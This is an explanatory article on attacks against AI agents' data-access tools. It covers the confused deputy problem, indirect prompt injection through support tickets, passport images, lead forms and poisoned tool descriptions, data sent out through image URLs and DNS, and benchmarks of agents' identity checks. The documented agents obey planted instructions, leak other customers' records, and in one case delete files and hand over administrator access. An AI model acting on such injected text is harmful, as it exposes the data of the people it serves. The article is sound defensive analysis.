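# Misuse of AI agents' data-access tools: over-broad retrieval, argument smuggling and crafted queries against embedding stores

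## How AI agents reach data, and what counts as intended scope

An AI agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, which let it take actions such as searching a document collection, querying a database or sending a message. Tools that read stored data are called data-access tools. They create a security problem because the account behind such a tool can often read far more than a task requires, and the model that decides what to request may follow instructions from the wrong person. An attacker who influences the model can then obtain records that the task did not require. Moving data to someone who is not entitled to it is called exfiltration.

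Programs with more authority than their users were already causing trouble on the shared computers of the 1970s. Language models add a newer problem because they cannot reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the text they should only process.

### The agent loop

An agent answers a request by going round a loop:

1. The application assembles a text for the model. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and a description of each tool, including the arguments the tool takes. An argument is a value that the model supplies, such as a search phrase, a customer number or a row limit.
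2. The model reads this text and writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. Ordinary software runs the call, using an account that the developer set up, and gets a result from the database or document store.
4. The software adds the result to the text, and the model reads the whole again. It may then write another call or finish.

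The model only writes the text of a tool call, and separate software runs it against the database, so any dependable check on a query has to be in that software. The result of each call is then added to the model's input alongside the developer's instructions, along with anything a stranger wrote in a retrieved document.

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show what happens when the software in step 3 checks nothing. Its one tool took a patient number and returned that patient's history. A user logged in as patient 1, asked for another patient's history, and got it. The application had checked the login on entry to the chat service, but the tool fetched the history for whichever patient number the model wrote.

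### Similarity search

A lookup by patient number or order number returns only exact matches. Document search usually looks for passages close in meaning to the query instead. A separate model converts each stored passage into an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. An embedding store, also called a vector store or vector database, holds these lists alongside the passages. The software converts each query in the same way, and the store returns the closest entries. Giving those passages to a language model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

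A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query q and a stored passage d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q · d multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squares. Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let the query be (4, 3), with length 5, and let the store hold three passages:

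- Passage A is (3, 4). The product is 12 + 12 = 24, the lengths are 5 and 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.
- Passage B is (10, 0). The product is 40, the lengths are 5 and 10, and the similarity is 40/50 = 0.80.
- Passage C is (−3, 4). The product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

Passage B is twice as long as the others and gains nothing by it, because only direction counts.

A plain top-k search returns the k entries nearest to the query, even if some are unrelated to it. With k = 2, the store returns A and B. With k = 3, it also returns C, which has nothing to do with the query. A developer can prevent this by setting a similarity threshold, so that the store returns only entries that are close enough to the query.

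Suppose passage A belongs to a different customer. It still scores 0.96 and ranks first, because the formula doesn't include ownership. Excluding A requires a metadata filter, which is a condition on stored labels such as customer or department. With the filter on, the same search for two entries returns B and C. The result depends on the query phrase, k, the threshold and the filter, and a developer may let the model set several of these. An attacker can exploit this through argument smuggling, which means getting something into an argument that widens or changes the request beyond what anyone authorised, or that carries data out.

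### Three levels of scope

As an example, an invented company handles customer support for a pharmacy, a bookshop and a bicycle dealer. These retailers are its tenants, meaning their data share one system but must stay separate. The company's support agent has three tools: document search, which covers an embedding store of manuals, policies and past support tickets; order lookup, which reads the order table; and a tool that posts a reply to the customer. A pharmacy customer asks when a parcel will arrive.

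| Level | Order rows | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the account can read | 50,000 | The permissions of the agent's database account |
| What the user may see | 40 | The rule that customers see only their own orders |
| What the task needs | 1 | The question the customer asked |

Intended scope is the data that the present task needs and that the person served may see. Here it is one row.

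The first level includes 49,960 rows that the second excludes. These rows are about other people, and returning any of them to this customer is a breach. The second level includes 39 rows that the third excludes, all of them the customer's own. Showing these to the customer does little harm, but once they are in the text that the model reads, an instruction planted by somebody else can make the agent send them elsewhere. A retrieval that returns all 40 rows is therefore still over-broad.

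The two gaps also differ in how far software can close them. A database can determine the 40 rows from the customer's identity alone, but identifying the 1 row depends on knowing what the customer meant. A developer can approximate this, for instance by requiring an order number and capping the rows per call, though some requests do need all 40.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, defines a scope violation as an agent exceeding its intended task, authority or access boundaries, and reports from a survey that such violations are becoming common in operation. The security company Snyk teaches the subject with a help-desk agent much like the one above. The agent's lookup tool can fetch any customer's record, so a support ticket worded like an internal procedure is enough to make the agent retrieve a full profile with billing history.

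### Prompt injection

The ticket in Snyk's lesson is a prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it is hidden in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a retrieved passage. Simon Willison, who coined the term in 2022, meant something narrower. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he explains that he was naming the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context, and regrets that many people now take the term to mean a user tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing.

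Willison took the name from SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and in an injection attack, somebody types a fragment of an SQL command into a web form and the database runs it. The well-known defence is a parameterised query, in which the developer sets the command in advance and passes the form entry separately, so the database can never run the entry as a command.

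In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because language models have no equivalent of the cure for SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently. A language model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, with no internal distinction between instructions and other material. His example is a recruiter's screening system that reads a CV with a hidden line telling it to approve the candidate. Developers can train models to prioritise the real instructions, label untrusted text or scan for known attacks. David C grants that such techniques can lower the odds of a successful attack, but doubts that anything will reduce them to zero. Some products advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a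 failing grade in web security; an attacker who fails can rephrase and try again.

### The confused deputy

If some injections will always succeed, the harm they can do depends on how much authority the agent has. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its caller and is tricked into using that authority for the caller. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

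In Hardy's story, a compiler on a commercial timesharing system had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

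Although no single line of the compiler was wrong, Hardy argues that it failed because it held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He rejects the obvious repairs because forbidding output to that directory would block legitimate uses, and a list of forbidden files would need revising with every new sensitive file. His solution is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler can then write the debugging output only where the user could have written it.

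Like the compiler, the support agent acts with authority from two sources. Its account has authority over 50,000 rows, while the customer has authority over only 40. A tool call that identifies a record only by order number doesn't show which authority should apply.

David C thinks language models make the confused deputy problem worse. He argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, but that a model is "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Quarkslab seems more hopeful and calls the confused deputy an authorisation issue with an ordinary fix. Its researchers added a line to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient, which blocked a request that had worked before. They then hid an instruction in a web page disguised as study data, and the assistant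 again disclosed another patient's record. The attack stopped only when the tool took the patient's identity from the login session rather than from the model.

This was one home-made application running a small model from 2024, so it does not show how often current models are misled by such a page. The fix does not depend on the model, and here the two positions are compatible. The model stays confusable, as David C holds, but a tool that takes identity from the session reduces the number of rows a confused model can reach from 50,000 to 40. Those 40 rows remain exposed to anyone else who can steer the agent.

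### Two attackers and three conditions

The choice of defence depends on who the attacker is. One possible attacker is a user who queries the agent directly, with a login, sight of every reply and the chance to try again after each refusal. This user wants the 49,960 rows that belong to others and doesn't need hidden text, as the first Quarkslab request showed. An identity check works well against this attacker.

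The other attacker is an outsider with no login, who plants text where the agent will read it. In the example, that could be a support ticket that the company later adds to its document store. When the pharmacy customer's question leads the agent to retrieve the planted passage, the agent is acting for the customer, with the customer's rights. Its request passes an identity check on order lookup, as it should, and the agent can read the customer's 40 rows. The outsider's difficulty is that the reply goes to the customer.

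It is safer to classify attackers by what data they are entitled to see and where they can receive it than by how their text reaches the agent. In the Quarkslab test, the logged-in user supplied the malicious page to get someone else's record.

Willison's three conditions for data theft, which he calls the lethal trifecta, describe what the outsider needs:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
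- a way to communicate externally.

An agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out can be tricked into collecting private data and sending it to an attacker. The support agent can read private data through order lookup and untrusted content through document search, and posting a reply can give it a way to send data out. If the customer's browser loads an image from an address written into the reply, that address can carry order details to the attacker's server. A link can do the same if the customer clicks it. By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen affected products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He notes that vendors usually responded by blocking the route through which data could be sent out.

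Not every condition on the list is necessary when the user is the attacker. The user types the untrusted content and receives the data in the ordinary reply, so an agent with no external connection can still leak one customer's orders to another.

David C relays a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An outsider isn't allowed to see any orders, so after reading an outsider's ticket the support agent couldn't look any up, and the customer would not learn when the parcel arrives. Developers who want the agent to use both old tickets and order lookup have to separate the two or accept some risk.

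### Where the standard lists place the problem

Security teams are likely to meet the names used in two public lists from OWASP, a non-profit known for cataloguing common software flaws. One list covers agents and the other covers language-model applications in general. The list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, was published in December 2025, and its second entry, ASI02, is Tool Misuse and Exploitation (OWASP, 2025). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises that entry as the misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. An order lookup that returns another customer's row fits this entry. Other parts of the same attack fall under ASI01, which covers the hijacking of an agent's goal through injected instructions, and the third entry, which covers the abuse of identity and privilege.

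OWASP (2026) revised its top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August 2026, and the list covers embedding stores under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that this entry now ranks ninth, with prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. The security vendor Invicti notes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the embedding entry fell from eighth place with its scope unchanged. FireTail's *LLM08* (2025) lists unauthorised access through misconfigured embeddings as part of that scope.

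For this edition, OWASP checked its community vote against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The low rank is still a poor guide for anyone who runs an embedding store, because the ranking covers all language-model applications, including ones without such a store, and because one tenant reading another's documents could just as easily count as disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second.

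MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is organised by what attackers do. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, gives each technique a code and a maturity grade, rising from feasible through demonstrated to realised, the grade for techniques seen in real attacks. Four entries cover most of the ground:

- Prompt injection (AML.T0051) is realised, although its indirect form is only demonstrated.
- AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) is demonstrated. MITRE points out that agents may have tools which their users cannot reach directly, so that an attacker gains access by going through the agent.
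- Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) is demonstrated. It has a sub-entry for RAG databases, which MITRE warns can include most of an organisation's internal documents.
- Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) is realised. The attacker encodes sensitive data in a tool's arguments, and a seemingly legitimate action such as an email or an updated customer record carries it out.

MITRE's grades are not quite consistent. It grades exfiltration through an agent's tool as realised, but grades the broader technique that includes it, invoking an agent's tool, as only demonstrated. A "demonstrated" grade in this catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used the technique in a real attack.

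## Tracing the paths by which data leaves its intended scope

A catalogue entry such as MITRE's describes a technique in general terms. Whether the technique works against a particular agent depends on who can write the text the agent reads, what its tools can fetch, and who can see what it sends or saves. A path is a combination of these that exposes data to someone not entitled to it. Developers can find most paths on paper, before they test anything.

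The procedure starts by assuming the worst case, as David C recommends, in which the attacker controls the model. Lynch and Harang (2025) give developers the same warning in *From Prompts to Pwns*, based on their work on NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The remaining step is to work out what the attacker would gain.

### Drawing up the paths

1. List everything the model reads. This includes the user's message, every record or document that a tool can return, uploaded files, and the descriptions of the tools themselves.
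2. Mark each source that an outsider can write to, whether directly or through a web form, an email address or an import. Go down to single fields, because a table that only staff can edit may still contain notes that customers typed.
3. List what each tool's account can read, which is often more than the developer meant it to read.
4. List every action that makes data visible to somebody else. Sending an email counts. So does saving a comment, opening a web address, displaying an image, or passing arguments to a tool that another company runs.
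5. Join each marked source to each reading tool and each exit, and work out who would receive the data. Strike out the combinations in which that person is entitled to it.

SecureLayer7, a firm that sells security testing, asks whether authorisation checks run before or after the tool call. The order matters because a filter on the agent's final reply runs too late if the data has already left in the arguments of an earlier call.

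In the support agent from the previous section, staff write the manuals and policies, so the marked sources are the customer's message and the past tickets. Connecting these sources to order lookup and the reply tool gives three paths.

| Text the attacker writes | Data the agent reads | Where the data comes out | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own message | Other customers' orders, if order lookup does not check identity | The reply | The customer |
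| A ticket from an outsider | The customer's 40 orders | An image address in the reply | The outsider's server |
| A ticket from an outsider | The customer's 40 orders | The reply, which the company saves as a ticket and later adds to the document store | Anyone whose search retrieves it |

The last path is easy to miss because the reply goes to the right person. But past tickets feed the document search, so a reply containing a pharmacy customer's whole order history could turn up months later in an answer to a bookshop customer. This can happen without an attacker if an agent puts too much in a reply.

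Breaking any one link in a path closes it. If the company stopped adding outsiders' tickets to the store, it would close both the second and third paths, but the agent would no longer learn from old tickets.

### Data that comes back on the attacker's own page

Each link in that table has a counterpart in a documented case. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park, a researcher at the security vendor Trend Micro's TrendAI unit, calls the general pattern return-to-tool: an indirect prompt injection in which the planted instruction makes the agent call its own authorised tools against the party it serves. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older attack that strings together pieces of code already present in a program, so the attacker doesn't have to supply any. In return-to-tool, the approved tools take the place of those pieces of code, and the planted text sets the order in which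 they are used.

Most of what Park presents as a new class of exploit is Hardy's confused deputy. The one real difference is that someone writing a support ticket can describe a goal in ordinary prose and leave the model to work out the calls, while Hardy's user had to type the exact name of the billing file into a field that the compiler accepted.

In the best-known early demonstration, in mid-2025, the security company General Analysis attacked a test project on Supabase, a hosted database service with a connector for coding assistants. The researchers put instructions in a support ticket, which any customer could file. A developer then asked the assistant, Cursor, to show recent tickets. Cursor's account bypassed the database's row-by-row access rules, so it could read a table of private access tokens, and it copied them into the ticket's thread, where the customer could see them. Supabase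 responded by recommending read-only connections and by wrapping query results in text that tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. A read-only connection blocks this path because the assistant can't write to the thread, but wrapping still relies on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

A read-only connection helps only if it actually prevents writes. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a simulated support service in which an agent read incoming tickets and answered in a comments table that customers could see. The same database held a table of login tokens and keys for other services, which the agent's account could read but customers could not. The researchers submitted a ticket worded like an internal procedure. The agent obeyed it, using one database call to read every token and another to write them all into the comments, where the attacker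 could see them by opening the ticket.

The second call should have failed because the connector was meant to be read-only, but a known flaw let a crafted query bypass the restriction. On 28 January 2026, TrendAI reported the flawed package to Docker, which distributed it. Docker confirmed the finding two days later and then removed the package, which users had by then downloaded more than 100,000 times. Removing the package deals with the flaw but leaves most of the path in place. A support agent needs some way to post replies, and an ordinary reply tool would have sent out the tokens just as well. The stronger fix is to stop the agent's account from reading the token table, which no support task requires.

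### The passport pipeline and its 13 models

Operators can't deny an agent access to a table it needs for its job. TrendAI showed this with a copy of the identity checks that banks run on new customers. A customer uploads a picture of a passport. Character-recognition software turns the picture into text, and an agent picks out the name, date of birth and other fields, saves them to a database and shows them to the customer for confirmation. The customer can see only that one record, while the agent can read and write the whole database.

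The researchers hid an instruction in the passport image, phrased as a note about an incomplete record. The instruction did not name a tool, but the agent inferred that it should read other customers' recent passport records. It wrote their details into the issuing authority field of the attacker's own record, and the confirmation page then displayed them. The fixed list of fields did not prevent this because one field accepted free text.

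To find out how widely this worked, the team had AI agents write 200 different hidden instructions and tried each on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. At most of the major vendors, at least one model leaked data, fully or partly, in response to at least one instruction. That is a low bar, since one success in 200 attempts was enough for a model to count. Park's preview of the experiment describes an attack reproduced across 13 frontier models, which a reader could easily take to mean that all 13 leaked, but the fuller account doesn't support that.

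It is still a bar that matters to a defender. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. A bank would probably notice if one applicant submitted 200 unusual passports, so an attacker would do better to test them on their own copy of the pipeline, as TrendAI did, and submit only what works. The independence assumption can overstate the attacker's chances, because a model that resists one phrasing may also resist similar ones.

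The experiment is less informative about current models, because newer ones have replaced many of those available when TrendAI (2026) presented it at a conference in early March. TrendAI expects the numbers to shift with each release and offers them as a measure of breadth, not as a ranking. The finding about the gap between one visible record and a whole readable database still holds, because that gap is the same size whatever the model.

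### Data that leaves in a web address

In the ticket and passport cases, the attacker could log in and read the data. An attacker without an account needs the data sent out, usually inside a web address, like the image address in the support agent's table.

Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that work on a company's customer records, has leaked data this way more than once. The entry point was Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce form through which members of the public submit their details as potential customers. In 2025 the company Noma Security planted instructions in such a form. Willison's *ForcedLeak* explains that the instructions took effect when an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent then collected the email addresses of the company's leads and put them into the address of an image. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM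 Data* reports that by 8 September 2025 Salesforce had released patches that stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs used the same form to plant instructions that made the agent collect company names and deal sizes with its record-query tool, according to Poireault (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. They chose those fields for the demonstration, but the tool could also reach contacts and other records. The data left without anyone clicking anything. It travelled through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, and so evaded the control meant to remove untrusted links. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese account of the research, identifies two triggers, the display of an image and the preview that the chat service Slack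 builds for a link.

Zenity reported the weaknesses in June 2026. Poireault writes that the link control was repaired on 18 August and treats the matter as closed from then. The Japanese account has a longer timeline because it includes a related weakness that let the agent post phishing messages in a company's Slack channels. Salesforce first made such posts show who had triggered them, then required a user to confirm each one. Zenity verified the last of these changes on 21 September.

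In April 2026, between those two reports, Capsule Security described leaks through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and both vendors issued patches, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026). In the two Agentforce cases with a documented fix, Salesforce mainly addressed the route by which data left. The public could still write to the lead record, and the agent could still query accounts while reading it. A company that had traced its data paths after the first report would have known that another way out would reopen them.

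Atlassian's Rovo shows why a list of the ways data can leave has to be based on the agent's tools, not its settings page. Rovo is an agent that works across Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Text hidden in the guide makes Rovo search Jira and Confluence, append what it finds to the attacker's web address, and open that address. The hidden text could also come from outside support tickets or connected services.

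The attack on Rovo succeeded even though the organisation in the test had switched off web search. That setting removed the search tool but left a separate tool for opening web pages, which accepted addresses the agent had composed itself. Rovo also displays images from addresses in its output, which gives data a second way to leave. PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI vendors, reported these findings to Atlassian on 23 May, and Atlassian assigned a case number. PromptArmor published more than two months later because it had heard nothing further and Rovo was still vulnerable.

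Neither exit was new. Zenity traces the image technique from June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Microsoft's Bing, to EchoLeak, a June 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a crafted email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reports three more chains against the same Copilot that also start from email and need no click. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products. For an agent that reads a mailbox, the second step of the procedure has an immediate answer, because the mailbox is a source that almost anyone can write to.

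### Poisoned tool descriptions

The first step of the procedure includes tool descriptions because the model uses them to decide when and how to call a tool. These descriptions often come from another company. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each tool server supplies its own descriptions. The server's operator can change them at any time.

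Microsoft (2026) described in June how an attacker can extract data by changing a tool's description. In the example, a finance team builds an agent to help with suppliers' invoices and gives it three tools: a list of approved suppliers, an email connector, and an outside service that checks bank details. The responsible manager approves the outside service without a separate security review. Later, a developer at the service changes the tool's description. The name and summary shown to users stay the same, but the new description tells the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in each call, supposedly to help detect fraud. Some configurations accept such changes without new approval.

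An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent fetches the invoices and sends them to the service as an extra argument in its request. The service keeps the invoices and returns a believable confirmation that the bank details are valid, so the answer looks normal to the analyst. This is argument smuggling used to send data out. A check on the user's identity would have passed, because the agent read the invoices with the analyst's own permissions.

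In most of the earlier cases, the attacker needed both a place to plant text and a separate way to get data out. The operator of a poisoned tool has both, because the agent reads the tool's description from the same server that receives its arguments. If the support company added a courier's parcel-tracking tool to its agent, it would have to add a row to its table listing the courier as both the source of the text and the recipient of the data.

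Microsoft says the pattern exploits no flaw in Copilot, so there was no patch to issue. It advises companies to review changes to tool descriptions as they would changes to a system prompt, to enable only the tools an agent needs, and to inspect outgoing arguments for sensitive data. It recommends a Microsoft product for nearly every step, though a team could compare each description with the last approved version without buying anything.

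The security company Invariant Labs first disclosed the technique in April 2025, and CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) extends the concern to the schemas and examples that accompany a tool. In a cruder variant, the whole tool is malicious from the start. Palmer's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026) reports that the security company ESET has found a large rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets in public repositories. Comparing versions doesn't help against tools that are malicious from the first version.

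### Why the usual defences did not stop these attacks

Park imagines a company that has done everything an auditor would ask, but whose agent still posts login tokens in a public comment thread. The company's defences all work as designed, but none of them acts on any step of the path by which the tokens leave.

A web application firewall inspects incoming requests for signs of an attack, such as fragments of database commands or malformed data. The planted ticket is a paragraph of polite English, so it contains none of these signs. It becomes an instruction only later, when a model reads it from the database, and the firewall does not inspect that exchange.

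Containers keep a compromised program from interfering with the rest of the machine, but in these attacks no program escapes its container. The agent accesses its database over the connection the developer set up, and the data leaves in a page or message that the application is supposed to produce.

Table-level permissions determine which tables an account can use, and Park argues that they fail because they do not control access to individual rows. This is correct for the passport pipeline. The agent has to read and write the passport table, so a table-level rule cannot separate the applicant's row from everyone else's or control what the agent writes into a field it may update. But TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* concedes that an ordinary table-level rule would have been the simplest remedy in the ticket case, since the agent had no need to use the token table. The permissions there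 were too loose, which is a different problem from using the wrong kind of control and much easier to fix.

The same article proposes cutting these paths by splitting the agent in two. One agent reads tickets but cannot write, and it can pass only a ticket number and a priority from 1 to 3 to a second agent, which can only change a ticket's priority. A planted instruction can still mislead the reading agent, but the worst result is a wrong priority, because two small numbers cannot hold a table of tokens. The method suits sorting tickets, but an agent that has to write free-text answers to customers needs a wider channel, so its developers need limits on the rows it reads and [controls on outgoing data](#) instead.

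### Demonstrations and real attacks

All the Supabase, TrendAI, Agentforce and Rovo results come from researchers who attacked test systems or reported weaknesses to vendors. The Japanese account of the Agentforce research reports no sign in public documents that anyone had used the weaknesses against a real company. Many of the researchers' employers also have products to sell. Zenity, for instance, found the flaws in Agentforce and sells the *Salesforce Agentforce Security Platform* to protect it. This is a reason to discount general claims about how exposed everyone is, but a weaker reason to doubt the particular findings, several of which the vendors confirmed by fixing them.

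Published descriptions can make these incidents seem better documented than they are. The OECD's incident monitor describes the Capsule Security findings as vulnerabilities "exploited in practice", but the summary is AI-generated and the facts it gives cover only researchers' discoveries and vendors' patches. Microsoft says attackers' use of poisoned tool descriptions was "observed in 2026" against a growing range of company agents, but withholds details of any affected organisation. Its invoice example illustrates a pattern and is not a documented theft.

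Evidence that outsiders are planting instructions is much firmer. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found real examples when searching a collection of two to three billion web pages a month, and that the security company Forcepoint also found some. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, counted 22 techniques for constructing such text on live sites and found one page with 24 separate attempts. The goals Unit 42 identified include leaking sensitive information, manipulating search rankings and making unauthorised payments, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sites found by the security company Zscaler were also aimed at payments. Planted pages show that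 people have attempted these attacks, but usually only an agent's operator can establish whether the agent obeyed.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes closed forums where criminals develop and advertise prompt injection tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) puts the starting price at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Some of the PDF samples direct an agent to send spreadsheets to an attacker-controlled address, the same kind of data theft the researchers demonstrated. Proofpoint, which sells a defence against such attacks, is unsure how reliably agents obey the hidden text. Its researcher Yaniv Miron said in July 2026 that the vast majority of reporting still came from research and speculation.

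The market and the attempts are real, but there is little public evidence of completed thefts from company databases. Such evidence would be scarce even if thefts were fairly common, because the attacks can be hard to detect. A Rovo user who reopened the chat after PromptArmor's attack saw the suggested ticket updates but no trace of the leak. In Microsoft's scenario, the default settings may raise no alert, and in TrendAI's, the database log lists every query under the agent's own account. A company that doesn't record which text preceded each tool call is unlikely to discover that its data was stolen.

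## Tying each query to the person it serves

In TrendAI's support-desk scenario, the database log listed every query under the agent's own account because that was the only identity the database received. Many other agents also send every user's request through one database login, called a shared service account, which the developer gives them. When the support agent requests an order, the database checks only whether the service account may read it, and that account may read all 50,000 orders.

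### What a shared account exposes

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the shared account among eight weaknesses of agents that analyse company databases. In its example, a user asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table. The request sounds like routine documentation work, but the agent opens a table of taxpayers' personal details that the user's own login could not open, and copies rows from it into the answer.

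The security company AppSec Labs found a similar fault in a client's customer-support chatbot, which could send requests directly to the client's internal systems. According to *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API*, a tester asked for their own account details and the full list of users in the same message. The chatbot made both requests, using an export function meant for administrators for the second, and the tester received other users' data.

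Published setup instructions often recommend more access than an agent needs. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the permissions requested in setup instructions with the operations in the code for 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases. For 207 of them (81.5%), the instructions called for more permissions than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers called for unrestricted or administrator access, although 31 of those servers had code only for reading and inserting rows. The study also found database credentials written into the code of 46 servers.

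These figures describe the access that the instructions recommend, and a careful operator can grant less. They also measure a different kind of excess access from the one in the support example. Ma and colleagues sorted permissions into reading, writing and administering, so a read-only account that can see every customer's orders would count as correctly limited. An operator who follows their advice would stop an agent from deleting the order table but could still let it read all 50,000 rows.

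### How reliably models refuse

If nothing else checks the request, the model's refusal is the only barrier between a customer and other people's orders. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that barrier with 93 simulated retail tasks. In each task, the user gave the email address of a customer on file but a name that did not match it. The agent's instructions required a consistent email, name and postcode before it disclosed anything. To pass, an agent had to notice the mismatch and avoid revealing or changing protected data.

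Human checkers found pass rates from 12%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to 73%, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, passed 65%, 62% and 38% of the tasks. Agents did no better when the name and the email address were obviously unrelated. The test left out the strongest current models, and an agent could fail by overlooking the mismatch without leaking anything, so the failure rates don't measure how often agents leaked data. Even the best pass rate is far too low for an access control. Lyu and colleagues advise developers to enforce identity checks in the tool or the service behind it.

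An attacker who can keep talking to an agent may succeed more often than one who gets a single attempt. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) includes support tasks involving false identities, where the agent must not, for example, issue a refund to someone it has not verified. Across 14 models, the attacks succeeded in 4.0% of runs without an active user and in 16.9% of runs with a simulated user who conversed with the agent. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so persuasion may not explain the whole increase. The 16.9% figure is more relevant to support agents because their users can always reply.

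Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, gave models database questions along with rules on which roles could read which tables and columns. Fewer forbidden queries got through when a separate step compared each generated query with the rules. Some still did, so an operator can't rely on this check to guarantee customers that access limits will hold.

### Forged claims of identity and authority

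A user can type a false claim, such as another customer's number or a job title with wider access. An outsider can also plant one in stored data, which Wang and colleagues call privilege scope forgery. The attacker writes a statement about who the user is, or what the session may access, into a field the agent will read. The model may then treat the statement as genuine and request more data than the task needs.

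Such a claim changes the model's query but not what the account can read. An attacker can therefore use it to get other people's rows only if the account already had access to them.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an attacker on the chat service Discord took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel the agent shared with its owner, the agent refused the attacker's requests because it checked the user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where the agent relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation. It deleted its own files and handed over administrator access. The paper suggests putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions. Software that compared the IDs before passing a message to the agent would be safer, because it would do so in every channel.

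Some companies ask for a detail that the real customer should know. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail test with two matching customer records, in which agents changed the wrong account and leaked its data when the lookup returned that account's record first. A lookup that took the user's street and checked it on the server prevented this as long as the user was truthful. It would also work for anyone else who knew the street, so the paper concludes that a real deployment needs authentication.

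### Taking identity from the session

The rule that follows is that user and tenant identifiers must come from the authenticated session and never from the model. A session is the record that the application creates when somebody logs in. An order-lookup tool that breaks the rule might look like this:

```
look_up_order(tenant_id, customer_id, order_number):
    return orders matching all three values
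```

The model fills in all three arguments, so a false claim that changes the customer number also changes whose orders come back. The corrected tool asks the model for one value:

```
look_up_order(order_number):
    tenant_id   = session.tenant_id
    customer_id = session.customer_id
    return orders matching all three values
```

The model can still write another customer's order number, but the lookup then finds nothing, because that number does not match the logged-in customer.

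Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) makes the same change to a tool that searches a user's transactions, after showing that a user could state a different user number in the request. Microsoft's engineers say the change stops attempts to reach other users' records but not other kinds of prompt injection. Developers can sometimes use a built-in setting instead of writing the code themselves. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes one that fills in a tool's user and tenant numbers from the login token.

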